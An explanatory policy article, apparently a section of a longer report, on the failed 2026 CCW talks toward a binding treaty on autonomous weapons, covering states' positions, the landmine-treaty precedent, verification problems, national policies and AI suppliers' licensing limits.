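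The review conference opened on 16 November with Russia blocking the agenda. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can stop a decision, and the text became weaker as the week went on. Løvold (2026) follows the wording through the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Under the text at about 2:00 a.m., states would still negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 it had been removed, along with the word "negotiate". States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

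Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, and he considers the result a failure. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry statement that calls the result a significant step forward. The ministry isn't neutral either, since a Swiss ambassador chaired the conference. Compared with the 2023 mandate, states have made some progress, moving from listing the elements of an instrument to writing one by a set date. They have not settled the main dispute, whether the instrument will be binding, and Russia and the United States can each still block a binding one within the CCW.

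### Where the main parties stand

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, calls machines that take life without human control "morally repugnant" and wants international law to ban them. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

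The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. That restriction would exclude houses and petrol stations, which become military objectives only when someone uses them for a military purpose.

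Under those two rules, piloted drones and target-following drones would stay legal. The rules would prohibit the Bakhmut attack, because the software targeted people, and the Zaporizhzhia attack, because fuel tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature. Armies could still send autonomous drones to look for tanks. But since Russia now attacks mostly on foot, the rule against targeting people would prohibit the use that a Ukrainian commander might want most. Governments that expect to fight a similar war have the same reason to resist that rule.

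Campaigners prefer a CCW protocol but do not want to depend on one. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told states before the conference that they had another procedural option if consensus failed. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) had already argued for taking negotiations outside the CCW, where nearly ten years of talks had not produced even voluntary commitments.

CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as the opposition among the military powers. A Russian diplomat told a UN debate in 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control and that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes China's position as strategically ambiguous. China has on occasion supported some kind of ban, while its army has sought AI that can find and strike targets on land, at sea and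 in space.

### What is left without the great powers

States that want binding rules soon will probably have to make them without Russia and the United States, as they did with landmines. When CCW talks in the 1990s produced only limits on anti-personnel landmines, a group of governments negotiated a complete ban outside those talks and signed it in Ottawa in 1997. Most countries joined, but Russia did not, and it has mined large parts of Ukraine. Since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The treaty came quickly but had the poorest coverage where a large war was most likely, which is close to what Muggah and Medish say about small coalitions.

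A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check. An inspector can count landmines in a warehouse, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be the same aircraft with different software, which a crew could change in minutes. Members would have to rely on testing records, training and investigations after an attack. A treaty might still be worth having, because it would settle what its members' armies may do and give companies in those countries a clear rule. It would do much less to reassure a state whose enemy had not signed.

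Even voluntary rules are losing support. According to Hiebert, more than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a plan for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 participants signed, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not. Hiebert wants middle powers to agree on a code of conduct anyway and keep it ready until the larger powers see its value. Muggah and Medish also expect middle powers to matter more, but describe these countries as bargaining issue by issue, which makes a coalition harder to sustain.

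Governments can set national policy faster than they can agree a treaty, and can reverse it just as fast. The Pentagon's 2023 revision of its directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but let the department decide what is appropriate. A January 2026 memo from Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered the removal of "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, which Hiebert says will extend to carrying out strikes. Suppliers can also set limits, but only on their own models. Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons until it could be sure they would not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in February 2026 and made a deal with OpenAI the same day. OpenAI's terms keep its models in the cloud, which the company says prevents anyone from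 building them directly into weapons.

Agreements between rivals may work better than any of this against a few narrow dangers. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave when they met at sea, though neither would have accepted limits on having a navy. A similar agreement could cover encounters between armed uncrewed boats. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such agreements suit governments that fear an accident, but they would not have protected anyone in Zaporizhzhia, where Russia meant to attack.

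Resilience doesn't require the other side's consent, and it is the only option that works against criminal groups, which don't sign agreements. For drones, it means interceptors, nets, shelters, spare power supplies and jamming. But the more reliably a defender can jam the link between a drone and its pilot, the more reason the attacker has to send drones that need no pilot.
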